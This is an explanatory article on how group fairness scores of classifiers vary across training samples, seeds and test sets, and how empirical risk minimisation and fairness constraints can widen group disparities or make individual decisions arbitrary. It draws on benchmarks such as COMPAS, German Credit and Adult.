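# Instability of fair classifiers across training data, and the amplification of representation disparity by empirical risk minimisation

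## Classifiers, group fairness and training on average loss

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. For example, it may predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to make or support decisions about people. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have developed the field of fair classification, which tries to keep classifiers from treating social groups unequally. The usual approach is to choose a number that compares the groups, such as the ratio of their acceptance rates, and adjust the classifier until that number looks acceptable.

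*Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) starts from the observation that a fair classification algorithm can return classifiers with noticeably different fairness scores when run on different samples from the same population. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that repeatedly training on the average loss of the users who have stayed can turn a small gap between groups, or no gap, into a large one.

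### Scores, thresholds and samples

Most classifiers work in two steps. A scoring function r turns a person's recorded features x into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the positive outcome. The classifier then decides positive if r(x) is at least a threshold τ, and negative otherwise. At τ = 0.5 it picks the more likely outcome. Other thresholds make sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets τ to the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. A lender who loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should lend only to applicants who score at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A slight shift in the scoring function could change the decision for an applicant who scores 0.86, but not for one who scores 0.99.

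The scoring function is learned from past records. Statisticians treat the population as a probability distribution over people, each with features, a group membership and a true outcome, and the training set as N independent draws from that distribution. This is a strong idealisation. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that real populations change over time while a distribution stays fixed, and that predictions often influence the outcomes themselves. Hashimoto and colleagues' result depends on dropping the assumption of a fixed population.

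A training set is one of many samples that could have been drawn from the same population. A learning algorithm maps a training set to a classifier, so a different sample will generally produce a different classifier.

The standard learning recipe is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write L(f, s) for the loss of classifier f on record s: in the simplest case 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, though in practice programmers train on a smoother stand-in. The quantity that matters is the expected loss over the whole population, which people call the risk, R(f). Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole population. ERM substitutes the average over the training set and picks the classifier that makes this average smallest:

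$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the family of classifiers considered, for instance all linear ones. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presents ERM as one of two general principles for learning from data. The other, structural risk minimisation, also limits the classifier's complexity.

Average loss weights every record equally, so it weights each group by its size. If group k makes up a share α_k of the population and has group risk R_k(f), the expected loss on its own members, then R(f) is the sum of α_k R_k(f). Suppose group A supplies 95% of the data and group B 5%. A model that errs on 10% of the people in each group has an average loss of 0.10. A model that errs on 8% of A and 30% of B has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.091. ERM, working as intended, selects the second model,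 although it errs on B three times as often as the first. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for this combination of a low average loss and a high loss for a small group. Their leading example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make many more errors on minority accents.

### Measuring a gap between groups

A group fairness metric is a number that compares a classifier's behaviour across groups. The most familiar public example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced a new arrest within two years. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* the reporters counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and everything above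 as higher risk, which gives these counts:

| Group | Next two years | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants | New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants | No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants | New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool rated higher risk. It is 44.8% (805/1,795) for black defendants and 23.5% (349/1,488) for white defendants, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated low risk. It is 28.0% (532/1,901) for black defendants and 47.7% (461/966) for white defendants, so both differences disadvantaged black defendants.

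The statistical rate, which lawyers and many researchers call disparate impact, is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other's. It does not use the true outcome. Black defendants received a low-risk rating, the favourable decision here, in 1,522 of 3,696 cases (41.2%) and white defendants in 1,600 of 2,454 (65.2%), so the statistical rate is 0.412/0.652 = 0.63. Parity is 1, and a common threshold is 0.8, after the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact law. Huang and Vishnoi take the smaller of the two possible ratios, so the number never exceeds 1.

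In hiring, the positive class is the good outcome, but in COMPAS it is the bad one. *Classification* warns that this reversal often confuses readers of fairness papers. The choice of positive class also changes the ratio. In the same table, the ratio is 0.348/0.588 = 0.59 for higher-risk ratings and 0.63 for lower-risk ratings, though both describe the same decisions.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data also contain a processing error, which raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in a corrected dataset. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each covers only people with the same outcome. The statistical rate depends on the mix of outcomes in each group, so the 0.63 figure is less reliable than those rates.

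No single metric settles whether a classifier is fair, so anyone who trains a fair classifier has to choose a metric first. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, similar shares of black (63%) and white (59%) defendants were arrested again, yet the error rates in the table are far apart. *Classification* proves that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its ratings. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces the fairness debate to the fact that even an ideal risk minimiser will generally have different error rates in different groups.

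### Where a fairness method can act

A fair classification algorithm is designed to do well on the chosen fairness metric as well as on accuracy, and it can work by changing the data, the training objective or the finished predictions. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, benchmarked several kinds of these algorithms and found that their fairness scores were surprisingly sensitive to how the data was split.

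Pre-processing changes the data. The method of Feldman and colleagues (2015) shifts the values of each attribute until its distribution is the same in every group. It does not change the outcome labels, and any ordinary learning algorithm can then run on the repaired data.

In-processing changes the training objective. Zafar and colleagues keep ERM but add a constraint on the treatment of groups. A direct constraint, such as requiring a statistical rate of at least 0.8, is non-convex, and standard optimisers handle it badly. Zafar and colleagues therefore limit the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary, which is more tractable. If members of one group are mostly on the favourable side, the covariance is large and the constraint rules the classifier out. In-processing requires access to the raw data and the training code.

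Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give each group its own threshold, chosen to match error rates across groups with the lowest loss. This works on any scoring model, even one bought from a vendor, and the result is optimal if the scores are. Critics object that two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their group.

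All these methods compute their corrections from group statistics in a single sample. Thresholds that equalise false positive rates across groups in a sample of 10,000 people only approximately equalise them in the population, and the approximation is worst for the group with the fewest records.

### Noise, bias, variance and the small group

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) explains why a classifier may err more often on one group by splitting each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that no classifier could avoid with the available features, as when two applicants have identical files but only one repays. Bias is the error in the algorithm's typical prediction, taken over all the training sets it might have received, compared with the best possible prediction. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has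 bias however much data it gets. Variance measures how much the prediction "bounces around" from one training set to another, in the words of Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert, whose definitions *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) adopts.

Chen and colleagues then show that the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 splits the same way:

$$\text{gap}=\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

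The three differences can cancel, so the gap may be zero even when one group has noisy outcomes and the other has unstable predictions. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, variance raises a group's error where the typical prediction is right, because any departure from it is a mistake, and lowers the error where the typical prediction is wrong, because a departure is sometimes correct.

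Each term in the formula calls for a different repair. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new variables reduce noise. A fairness constraint reduces none of the three. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model without new information can close the gap only by adding bias or variance. They tested the approach on income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, and concluded that collecting data often narrows a gap without reducing accuracy.

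Small groups suffer most from variance, since fewer records pin down the part of the model that concerns them. They also make the gap hard to measure. If a classifier accepts a true share p of a group, and an auditor observes n members of it, the observed share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula follows from the fact that the variance of a group's average equals the variance of one member's value divided by the group's size. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) derives this result to argue for caution about sparse groups. If p = 0.2, the standard error with 100 people is 0.04, so the observed share will usually lie between 12% and 28%. With 10,000 people the standard error is ten times smaller, 0.004, and the range shrinks to roughly 19.2% to 20.8%.

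Suppose a classifier's true acceptance rate is 20% in both groups, and the sample has 10,000 people from the large group and 100 from the small one. The classifier fails the 80 percent test if the small group's observed rate falls below about 16%, one standard error under the true rate. This happens by chance in roughly one sample out of six. Error rates are estimated even less precisely, because a false positive rate, for example, uses only the members with a negative outcome. If half of the 100 have one, n is 50 and the standard error at the same 20% rate rises from 0.04 to 0.057.

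Chance can hide real gaps as well as create false ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated data with a true gap of 0.15, which a significance test detected in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. A finding of "no significant disparity" for a very small group is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists. Publishing a confidence interval with every metric is the obvious remedy, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cautions that the common way to build one, resampling the data at hand, becomes unreliable when a group is extremely small.

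A new split of the data changes both the training and test records, so analysts usually see training variance and measurement error combined. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, trained plain ERM models ten times per dataset, with a new split and random seed each time, and recorded the gap in acceptance rates between men and women. On the German credit data, with 1,000 records, the gap averaged 7.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4.35. On an income dataset from the American Community Survey, with 195,665 records, it averaged 9.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.31. The second standard deviation is about 14 times smaller, which matches the square root of the ratio of the dataset sizes. The datasets differ in much besides size, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, but sampling alone would produce a difference of about this order.

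## How much fairness scores move between training splits

Early studies of fair classification tended to clean their data in their own way and to judge a method on one or two measures, which made the methods hard to compare. Friedler and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which every algorithm gets the same cleaned data, the same training and test splits and the same list of accuracy and fairness measures. They used five datasets:

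| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Size of a one-third test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion after an exam | 39 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | 333 |
| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | New arrest for a violent crime within two years | 1,337 |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | New arrest within two years | 2,056 |
| Adult Income | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 a year | 10,054 |

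The Ricci data come from a US Supreme Court case about firefighter promotions. The Adult data come from the 1994 census, and the count excludes 2,399 records with missing values that Friedler and colleagues removed.

Four of the algorithms have no fairness component: a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression. The other four are fairness methods, including Feldman and colleagues' data repair and Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. Kamishima and colleagues (2012) add an unfairness penalty to the training loss of logistic regression. Calders and Verwer (2010) train a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then adjust the probabilities in small steps to bring the groups' acceptance rates together.

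Friedler and colleagues ran each algorithm on ten random splits, with two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing, and computed the standard deviation of every measure over the ten runs. No algorithm was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the method of Zafar and colleagues had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness. But its disparate impact varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. The variance was much larger when they defined groups by race and sex together than when they used either alone. They advised researchers to report results over a moderate number of random splits rather than just one.

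Huang and Vishnoi cited two results from this benchmark to motivate their work on stability. On Adult, the standard deviation of the statistical rate was 2.4 percentage points for Kamishima and colleagues' method, with race as the attribute, and 4.1 points for Zafar and colleagues' method, with sex. A method whose statistical rate averages 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.041 would fall below the 0.8 threshold in about one split in six, and a company that trains once would not know whether its split was one of those. The benchmark's standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only ten splits. If the splits were independent, a 95% interval around the 4.1 points would run from about 2.8 to 7.5.

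### How much of the spread is test noise

Friedler and colleagues redrew the test set with each split, so their standard deviations include test noise, the variation in a single fixed classifier's scores across different samples of people.

German Credit shows how large this part can be. The dataset is 69% men and 31% women, according to *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), so a test third has about 230 men and 103 women. Take a classifier that nobody retrains and that accepts 70% of each sex. The women's observed acceptance rate has a standard error of 4.5 points and the men's 3.0 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of

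$$\sqrt{4.5^2+3.0^2}\approx 5.4 \text{ points}$$

Friedler and colleagues drew all ten test sets from the same 1,000 records, so the sets overlapped, which lowers the expected spread between splits to about 4.4 points. The corresponding spread in the statistical rate is about 0.06. Error rates are noisier because they are computed on fewer people. If 30% of the women are bad risks, the women's false positive rate is based on 31 people, and its standard error is nearly 9 points at a true rate of 40%.

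The estimate of 4.4 points is close to the 4.35 that Han and colleagues measured with retraining included. The comparison is rough because their split sizes and acceptance rates may differ from those assumed here, but on a dataset this small, test noise could account for most of the variation in benchmark results.

Test noise also matters on Adult, although it is 30 times larger, because the statistical rate is a ratio and few people in the data have high incomes. If a fixed classifier predicts a high income for 20% of men and 16% of women, the statistical rate varies between splits with a standard deviation of about 3 points. This figure would change with other acceptance rates, but some of the 4.1-point variation in Zafar and colleagues' method probably comes from the test set.

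Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, measured test noise directly. They trained logistic regression models once, froze them, and made 800 new test sets by the bootstrap, which means drawing people from the held-out data with replacement. For COMPAS they trained on 5,000 people and held out 1,150. For South German Credit, a version of the German data, they trained on 600 and held out 400, and compared people aged 25 or younger with everyone else. Their fairness metric was the gap in true positive rates. They published variances, and the table gives the square roots, in percentage points, for models that do not use the protected attribute as an input:

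| Data and model | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 21.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| COMPAS, post-processed for equal true positive rates | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| South German Credit, ordinary | 11.0 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| South German Credit, post-processed | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

The ordinary models' gaps vary about three times as much as their accuracy, although nothing about the models changes. Accuracy uses everyone in the test set, while the gap is the difference between two noisy rates that include only people with a positive outcome.

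Post-processing lowers the standard deviation of the COMPAS gap from 4.5 to 2.5 points, but most of that fall comes from taking the absolute value. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap has a standard deviation of 4.5 points around it, the absolute gap has an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Kamp and colleagues found 3.5 and 2.5. So the post-processing moved the gap close to zero, and the measurement stayed about as noisy as before. The same problem affects any comparison between the spread of a fair method and that of an unfair one, because taking the absolute value makes gaps near zero look steadier.

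Separating the effect of training from test noise takes two sets of runs. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), one set fits a new classifier to each of many 1,000-person subsamples, and the other trains one classifier and recomputes its fairness metrics on repeated samples of 1,000 people. The spread in the second set is all test noise, and any extra spread in the first comes from training. A researcher with plenty of data can get a similar result by keeping one large test set and redrawing only the training records.

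### Variation from training alone

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, kept a single split throughout to remove test noise and still found large swings in fairness. They trained a small neural network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training records, to predict income from US census survey data. The randomness came from the initial weights and the order of the records, which the training program reshuffled at every epoch. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate.

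A classifier was trained 50 times in each of three settings. When both the initial weights and the data order were random, average odds varied widely. Fixing the order shrank the range sharply, but fixing only the weights left it as wide as before. In runs that shared an order, average odds rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of about 0.94. The F1 score, a measure of overall performance, hardly moved in any setting.

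Ganesh and colleagues trace the effect to under-represented groups. The network is less certain about members of these groups, so a small change in the model flips more of the predictions about them. The latest batches of records have the most influence on the current model. By choosing the order of the records for a single epoch, Ganesh and colleagues could raise or lower the fairness score with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to repair a model or, dishonestly, to make one pass an audit. Three fairness methods they tested, including one that reweights the training records, did not remove the variance.

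The fairness score varies about as much between late epochs of one run as between separate runs, so a developer without the compute for 50 runs can estimate the instability by tracking one run's score over time. This works for models that keep changing after their accuracy has settled. A logistic regression solved to its single optimum is the same whatever the order of the training records, and varies only when the data change.

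Training noise can exceed test noise in large models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech model, each with a different random seed. The normalised gap between ethnic groups had a standard deviation of 0.108 across the six runs. If two systems were each trained once, their gaps would have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.30 for the difference to be distinguishable from the effect of the seed.

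The number of runs needed depends heavily on the training setup. To detect a difference of 0.5 in the study's other fairness metric, a developer needs five seeds when training on 460 hours of speech but only one when training on 960 hours. For accents, a developer would need 94 seeds, which the study describes as "more than anyone will train". These estimates come from six runs, so the study treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. An earlier benchmark by the same team measured only the noise from the choice of test recordings. On one dataset, the interval excluded zero in only 5 of 36 comparisons between models on accent and in none of 36 on gender. On a dataset with about eleven times as many labelled recordings, 47% to 78% of the intervals excluded zero. The new study found that the training seed adds more variation than the choice of test recordings, so even those intervals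 were too narrow to support a claim about which training method is fairer.

### Tuning as an explanation

A year after the benchmark, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) gave a less alarming reading of it in *FairPrep*. They found several departures from good practice in the benchmark's code. The code tuned the fairness methods' hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) but left the ordinary models underneath at their defaults. It also chose the fairness methods' settings by their test-set scores, so those scores were no longer a fair test of performance on unseen people. It did not put numerical features on a common scale. It also did not fix the random seeds of the splits, so Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the original runs, though they saw a similar level of variability with default settings.

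For their main experiment they returned to German Credit. They used 16 random seeds, each splitting the data into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, for a total of 1,344 runs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees, both with default settings and with settings tuned by five-fold cross-validation, and combined them with two pre-processing and two post-processing methods. In many cases tuning raised accuracy and reduced the spread in the fairness scores. With the data repair method of Feldman and colleagues, for instance, tuning made both the logistic regression and the decision tree more accurate and their disparate impact steadier.

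A second experiment tested feature scaling in 216 runs on the 118 Ricci records. Logistic regression trained on unscaled features often ended with an accuracy below 50%. Decision trees were unaffected because they split on one feature at a time, so the features' scales don't matter. A benchmark that includes failed models will show large swings that have little to do with fairness methods.

Schelter and colleagues write in their abstract that the high variability is often an artefact of a lack of tuning, but in their results they write only that it might be. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording. They show the reduction in variability in scatter plots, without standard deviations for each method. Their main experiment used German Credit and left out the methods of Zafar and Kamishima, so it does not directly test the 4.1 and 2.4 points on Adult. Tuning also does not remove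 the noise from a small test set. A test set of 200 people has about 62 women, and a fixed classifier that accepts 70% of each sex would still show a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the statistical rate between splits.

Later work supports FairPrep's central point that an untuned baseline makes a fairness comparison unreliable. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) carefully tuned ordinary ERM on seven image datasets before comparing it with other methods. The choice of optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both fairness and accuracy, while network depth and batch size mattered less. Most specialised fairness methods did not significantly outperform the tuned ERM model. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

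The data used to set a fairness correction can matter as much as its tuning. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available program that picks a separate decision threshold for each group after training. In a test using a random forest and 395 school records, the program widened the gap in acceptance rates between boys and girls from 0.235 to 0.363. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, and the program chose its thresholds on those same records, where the scores are a poor guide to new students. When Narla chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell to 0.007.

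### Small groups and types of method

How much fairness scores vary between training splits depends more on the size of the smallest group than on the size of the dataset. The scores were steady in Han and colleagues' census data, where both groups were large. An equally large dataset can still give unreliable scores if one of its groups has only a few dozen members.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. They used 168,550 records, with 42,138 of them in the test set. They tried six corrections to the model's predictions and reran one of them with 20 random seeds. For gender and residency, each group's scores were the same in all 20 runs. The only visible change was in the false positive rate for the 778 students of unknown age, which varied within a range of 0.005.

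The scores were almost perfectly stable because the seed affected only a small helper model inside the correction. McConvey and colleagues did not draw a new split or retrain the main model, the two sources of spread in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark. For gender, the correction changed no predictions, so the scores could not vary.

The test set also had 42 students of unknown gender, 18 of whom completed their programmes. The model correctly predicted completion for 66.7% of those 18 in each of the 20 runs, but when McConvey and colleagues resampled the test set, the 95% interval for that rate ran from 44% to 88%. Repeating the runs with different seeds does not measure this uncertainty, and it does not show that the correction worked. The program treats the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, that group was international students, whom the model already predicted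 to succeed more often than domestic students. In all 20 runs, the correction raised international students' rate of favourable predictions from 91.6% to 95.6% and widened the gap.

Tiny groups have the most effect on metrics that compare the best-treated and worst-treated of several groups. Narla's COMPAS test set has 1,235 defendants in six racial groups, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. An error rate for one person is either 0 or 1. For one model, the equalized odds gap (the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates) was 1.000, the worst possible value, but it was 0.296 without the groups of fewer than 30 people. With logistic regression, the tiny groups also made the ThresholdOptimizer correction appear to widen the gap in acceptance rates, from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups of at least 30 people, it narrowed the gap from 0.385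 to 0.187.

When groups are a little larger, researchers usually can't detect a change. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports tests with five seeds and bootstrap intervals from 1,000 test documents. The protected ethnic group had 136 documents under one definition and 59 under another. The change in the gap between groups did not differ from zero consistently across seeds for any of seven legal articles. With 59 documents, a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a moderate improvement or harm could easily go unnoticed.

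The type of fairness method also matters, though the evidence is less direct. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) deliberately biased the training data, by under-representing a group or corrupting its outcome labels, and measured each method's fairness and error as the bias increased. Many fair classifiers varied widely on both measures and often became unfair. Three methods remained stable, all of which reweight the training records: the standard reweighing method, a correction for biased labels by Jiang and Nachum, and exponentiated gradient, which solves a fairness-constrained problem as a series of reweighted ones. Plain logistic regression was also reasonably stable, and often fairer than many of the fair classifiers. Deliberate bias is a harsher test than a new random split, so the ranking of methods may not carry over exactly, but it fits Friedler and colleagues'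 results, where an accurate and fair method could also be unstable.

Post-processing can also add randomness. To match error rates between groups exactly, ThresholdOptimizer sometimes has to choose at random between two thresholds for the same person. Narla fixed the seeds of all the underlying classifiers and still got different fairness scores from otherwise identical runs, because ThresholdOptimizer's own seed was unset by default. After Narla passed a seed to all 22 calls that make the final predictions, two consecutive runs gave identical results on every metric.

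## How individual decisions change, and how a fairness constraint can add to it

A group fairness metric measures how many people in each group get each decision, but not which people. Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and its classifier accepts 300 of the men and 270 of the women, a statistical rate of 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. After retraining on newer records, the classifier still accepts 300 men and 270 women, but 30 of those men and 27 of those women were previously rejected, and it now rejects 30 men and 27 women it previously accepted. The statistical rate is still 0.9, yet 114 of the 1,000 applicants get a different decision. If the newly accepted and newly rejected applicants within each group would have repaid at the same rate, the error rates do not change either.

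Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, meaning that models with similar accuracy disagree about individuals. If a rejected applicant among the 114 asked why, the lender could say little more than that it had used one set of records rather than another.

### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on different resamples of the COMPAS training records and compared the predictions for two defendants. All 100 models predicted that the first would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. Each model makes one prediction per defendant, so an auditor with only one model could not tell that the second defendant's prediction depends on which resample was used for training.

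Self-consistency measures this for each person. It is the probability that two models trained on different samples give the same person the same decision. To estimate it, a researcher trains B models and counts how many predict the negative class (B₀) and how many the positive class (B₁). There are B(B−1) ordered pairs of different models, and 2·B₀·B₁ of those pairs disagree, so

$$SC = 1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

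Cooper and colleagues usually trained 101 models. If 50 of them predict one class and 51 the other, 5,100 of the 10,100 ordered pairs disagree and self-consistency is 0.495, the lowest possible value. If the split is 20 to 81, 3,240 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 0.68, even though about one model in five disagrees with the majority. With only five dissenting models, it is 0.905.

The formula for self-consistency does not use the true outcome. This is an advantage when the recorded outcomes are biased, as arrest records may be, but it also means that 101 models can all give a person the same wrong prediction. Self-consistency is a property of a learning procedure, including its decision threshold, and not of any single model.

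Cooper and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, for their main illustrations. They split each dataset into training and test records, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training records, trained a forest on each sample and computed self-consistency for everyone in the test set. They repeated this on ten splits, and the results barely changed between splits.

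On COMPAS, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 forests dissented from the majority about them. Nearly a quarter had a value of about 0.5. Replacing one forest with another would reverse the decision for about half of that quarter, or roughly 12% of everyone in the test set. The average gaps between racial groups in error rates were nevertheless small. (Cooper and colleagues go on to argue that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once this variation is averaged out.)

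On Old Adult, the 1994 census data, by contrast, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but decisions about men were less consistent than decisions about women. Cooper and colleagues measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which compares the share of each group at or below each level of self-consistency and adds up the absolute differences across all levels. If one group is less consistent at every level, the distance equals the difference between the groups' average self-consistency. It was 0.127 on Old Adult, about a quarter of the whole range from 0.495 to 1, and a negligible 0.007 on COMPAS. The COMPAS forests were far more arbitrary, but about equally so for both racial groups, so a comparison between groups would not reveal this arbitrariness.

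These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. A bootstrap sample repeats some records and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, so each forest was trained on less information than a fresh sample of the same size would provide. Random forest training is also random, which adds disagreement unrelated to the data.

### How a constraint can turn one best model into two

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a fairness constraint can increase disagreement among the remaining models, even though it rules some models out. They measure disagreement by ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least two models in a set give different decisions.

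Ambiguity is a stricter measure than self-consistency. If 100 models accept a person and one rejects them, their self-consistency is 0.98, but they count fully towards ambiguity. Ambiguity also never decreases as models are added to the set, so comparisons are meaningful only between sets of the same size.

Their Proposition 3.1 says that accuracy and group fairness together put almost no limit on ambiguity. Take any dataset, any error rate ε up to 50% and any number of models m, with no restriction on what the models may look like. Then there is a set of m models, each with an error rate of at most ε and each equally accurate in every group, whose ambiguity is

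$$\min\{100\%,\ m\varepsilon\}$$

The proof builds such a set by dividing each group into slices that each contain a share ε of its members, and giving each model a different slice to get wrong. With ε = 10% and ten models, every model is 90% accurate in every group, but each person gets a wrong decision from exactly one model, so ambiguity is 100%. Ambiguity can never exceed mε, because models can disagree about a person only if at least one of them is wrong, and m models with error rate ε can be wrong about at most a share mε of people in total.

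The proposition uses artificial models to show what is possible. Even in this worst case for ambiguity, any two of the ten models agree on 80% of people. The proposition covers only one fairness metric, equal accuracy across groups, and requires groups large enough to divide into slices. In practice, it is useful as a warning that good accuracy and fairness scores do not guarantee consistent decisions.

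A simpler example shows how a constraint can create disagreement. Each person has a single feature x, and the classifier accepts everyone whose x is above a cutoff. Long and colleagues chose a population with two groups in which a cutoff of 0 makes fewer errors than any other cutoff. They measured unfairness by average odds, the mean gap between the groups in true and false positive rates, which is 0.15 at the cutoff of 0.

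Now suppose the developer requires an average gap of at most 0.10, which rules out the cutoff of 0. A cutoff low enough to accept everyone has no gap, and neither does one high enough to reject everyone, so the developer can meet the requirement by moving the cutoff far enough in either direction. Errors increase with distance from 0, so the best choice on each side is the cutoff closest to 0 that meets the requirement. These two cutoffs have the same error rate and the same gap. The requirement has therefore replaced a unique best classifier with two equally good ones, and the lower cutoff accepts everyone whose x lies between the two, while the higher one rejects them.

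This happens because the set of allowed cutoffs has a hole in the middle, which makes it non-convex. Many fairness constraints are non-convex because a gap between groups can shrink in more than one way.

Long and colleagues use the example to explain why models trained on the same data disagree, but it also implies instability when the data change. The lower cutoff accepts the people in between and errs on those with a negative outcome, while the higher cutoff rejects them and errs on those with a positive one. The two cutoffs make equally many errors when exactly half of the people in between have a positive outcome. In any finite sample the share will usually be slightly above or below half by chance, and the training procedure will choose whichever cutoff makes fewer errors. Each new sample therefore gives everyone in between about an even chance of being accepted, so their self-consistency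 is about 0.5, and a larger sample does not raise it.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties make the result similarly unstable until the sample is large. If 52% of the people between the two cutoffs have a positive outcome, the lower cutoff is better. The higher one would still look better in about a third of samples with 100 people in that range, but in almost none with 10,000. This calculation ignores small shifts in the two cutoffs from sample to sample. Without the constraint, the learned cutoff would move slightly around 0, affecting only people very close to 0.

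### What happened to students' predictions

Long and colleagues tested the effect on two education datasets and on Adult. One education dataset follows US high-school students, and the task is to predict whether a student's ninth-grade marks are above the median. The other, ENEM, contains results from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regressions with ten random seeds each, then applied several fairness methods to every model. They grouped the resulting models by accuracy and fairness, and measured how much each person's score varied within a group.

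In the leading example, a random forest that predicts student performance, models trained without the fairness method mostly agreed. With the fairness method, predictions were consistent across seeds for about half of the students, but for about 20% they were close to a coin flip. On ENEM, the fairness methods would look like a clear success to a developer who checked only group fairness and accuracy, because they cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

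The effect depended on the method. On ENEM, exponentiated gradient and reject option classification (which changes decisions near the threshold to favour the disadvantaged group) made scores vary less from model to model for half the students and much more for the other half. A third method, which Long and colleagues call Leveraging, produced models that agreed on 90% of students. With exponentiated gradient, models varied by similar amounts under loose and tight constraints, and far more than the ordinary models in both cases.

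Part of the measured increase may come from a change in the scale of the scores. An ordinary random forest might give a borderline student 0.48 with one seed and 0.52 with another, so the decision changes but the score barely does. Exponentiated gradient gives scores mostly close to 0 or 1, and reject option classification and Leveraging output only the final decisions, so the same change of decision produces a much larger variation in scores. The decisions for the 20% did depend on the seed, but comparing score variation before and after the correction exaggerates how many new reversals the correction caused.

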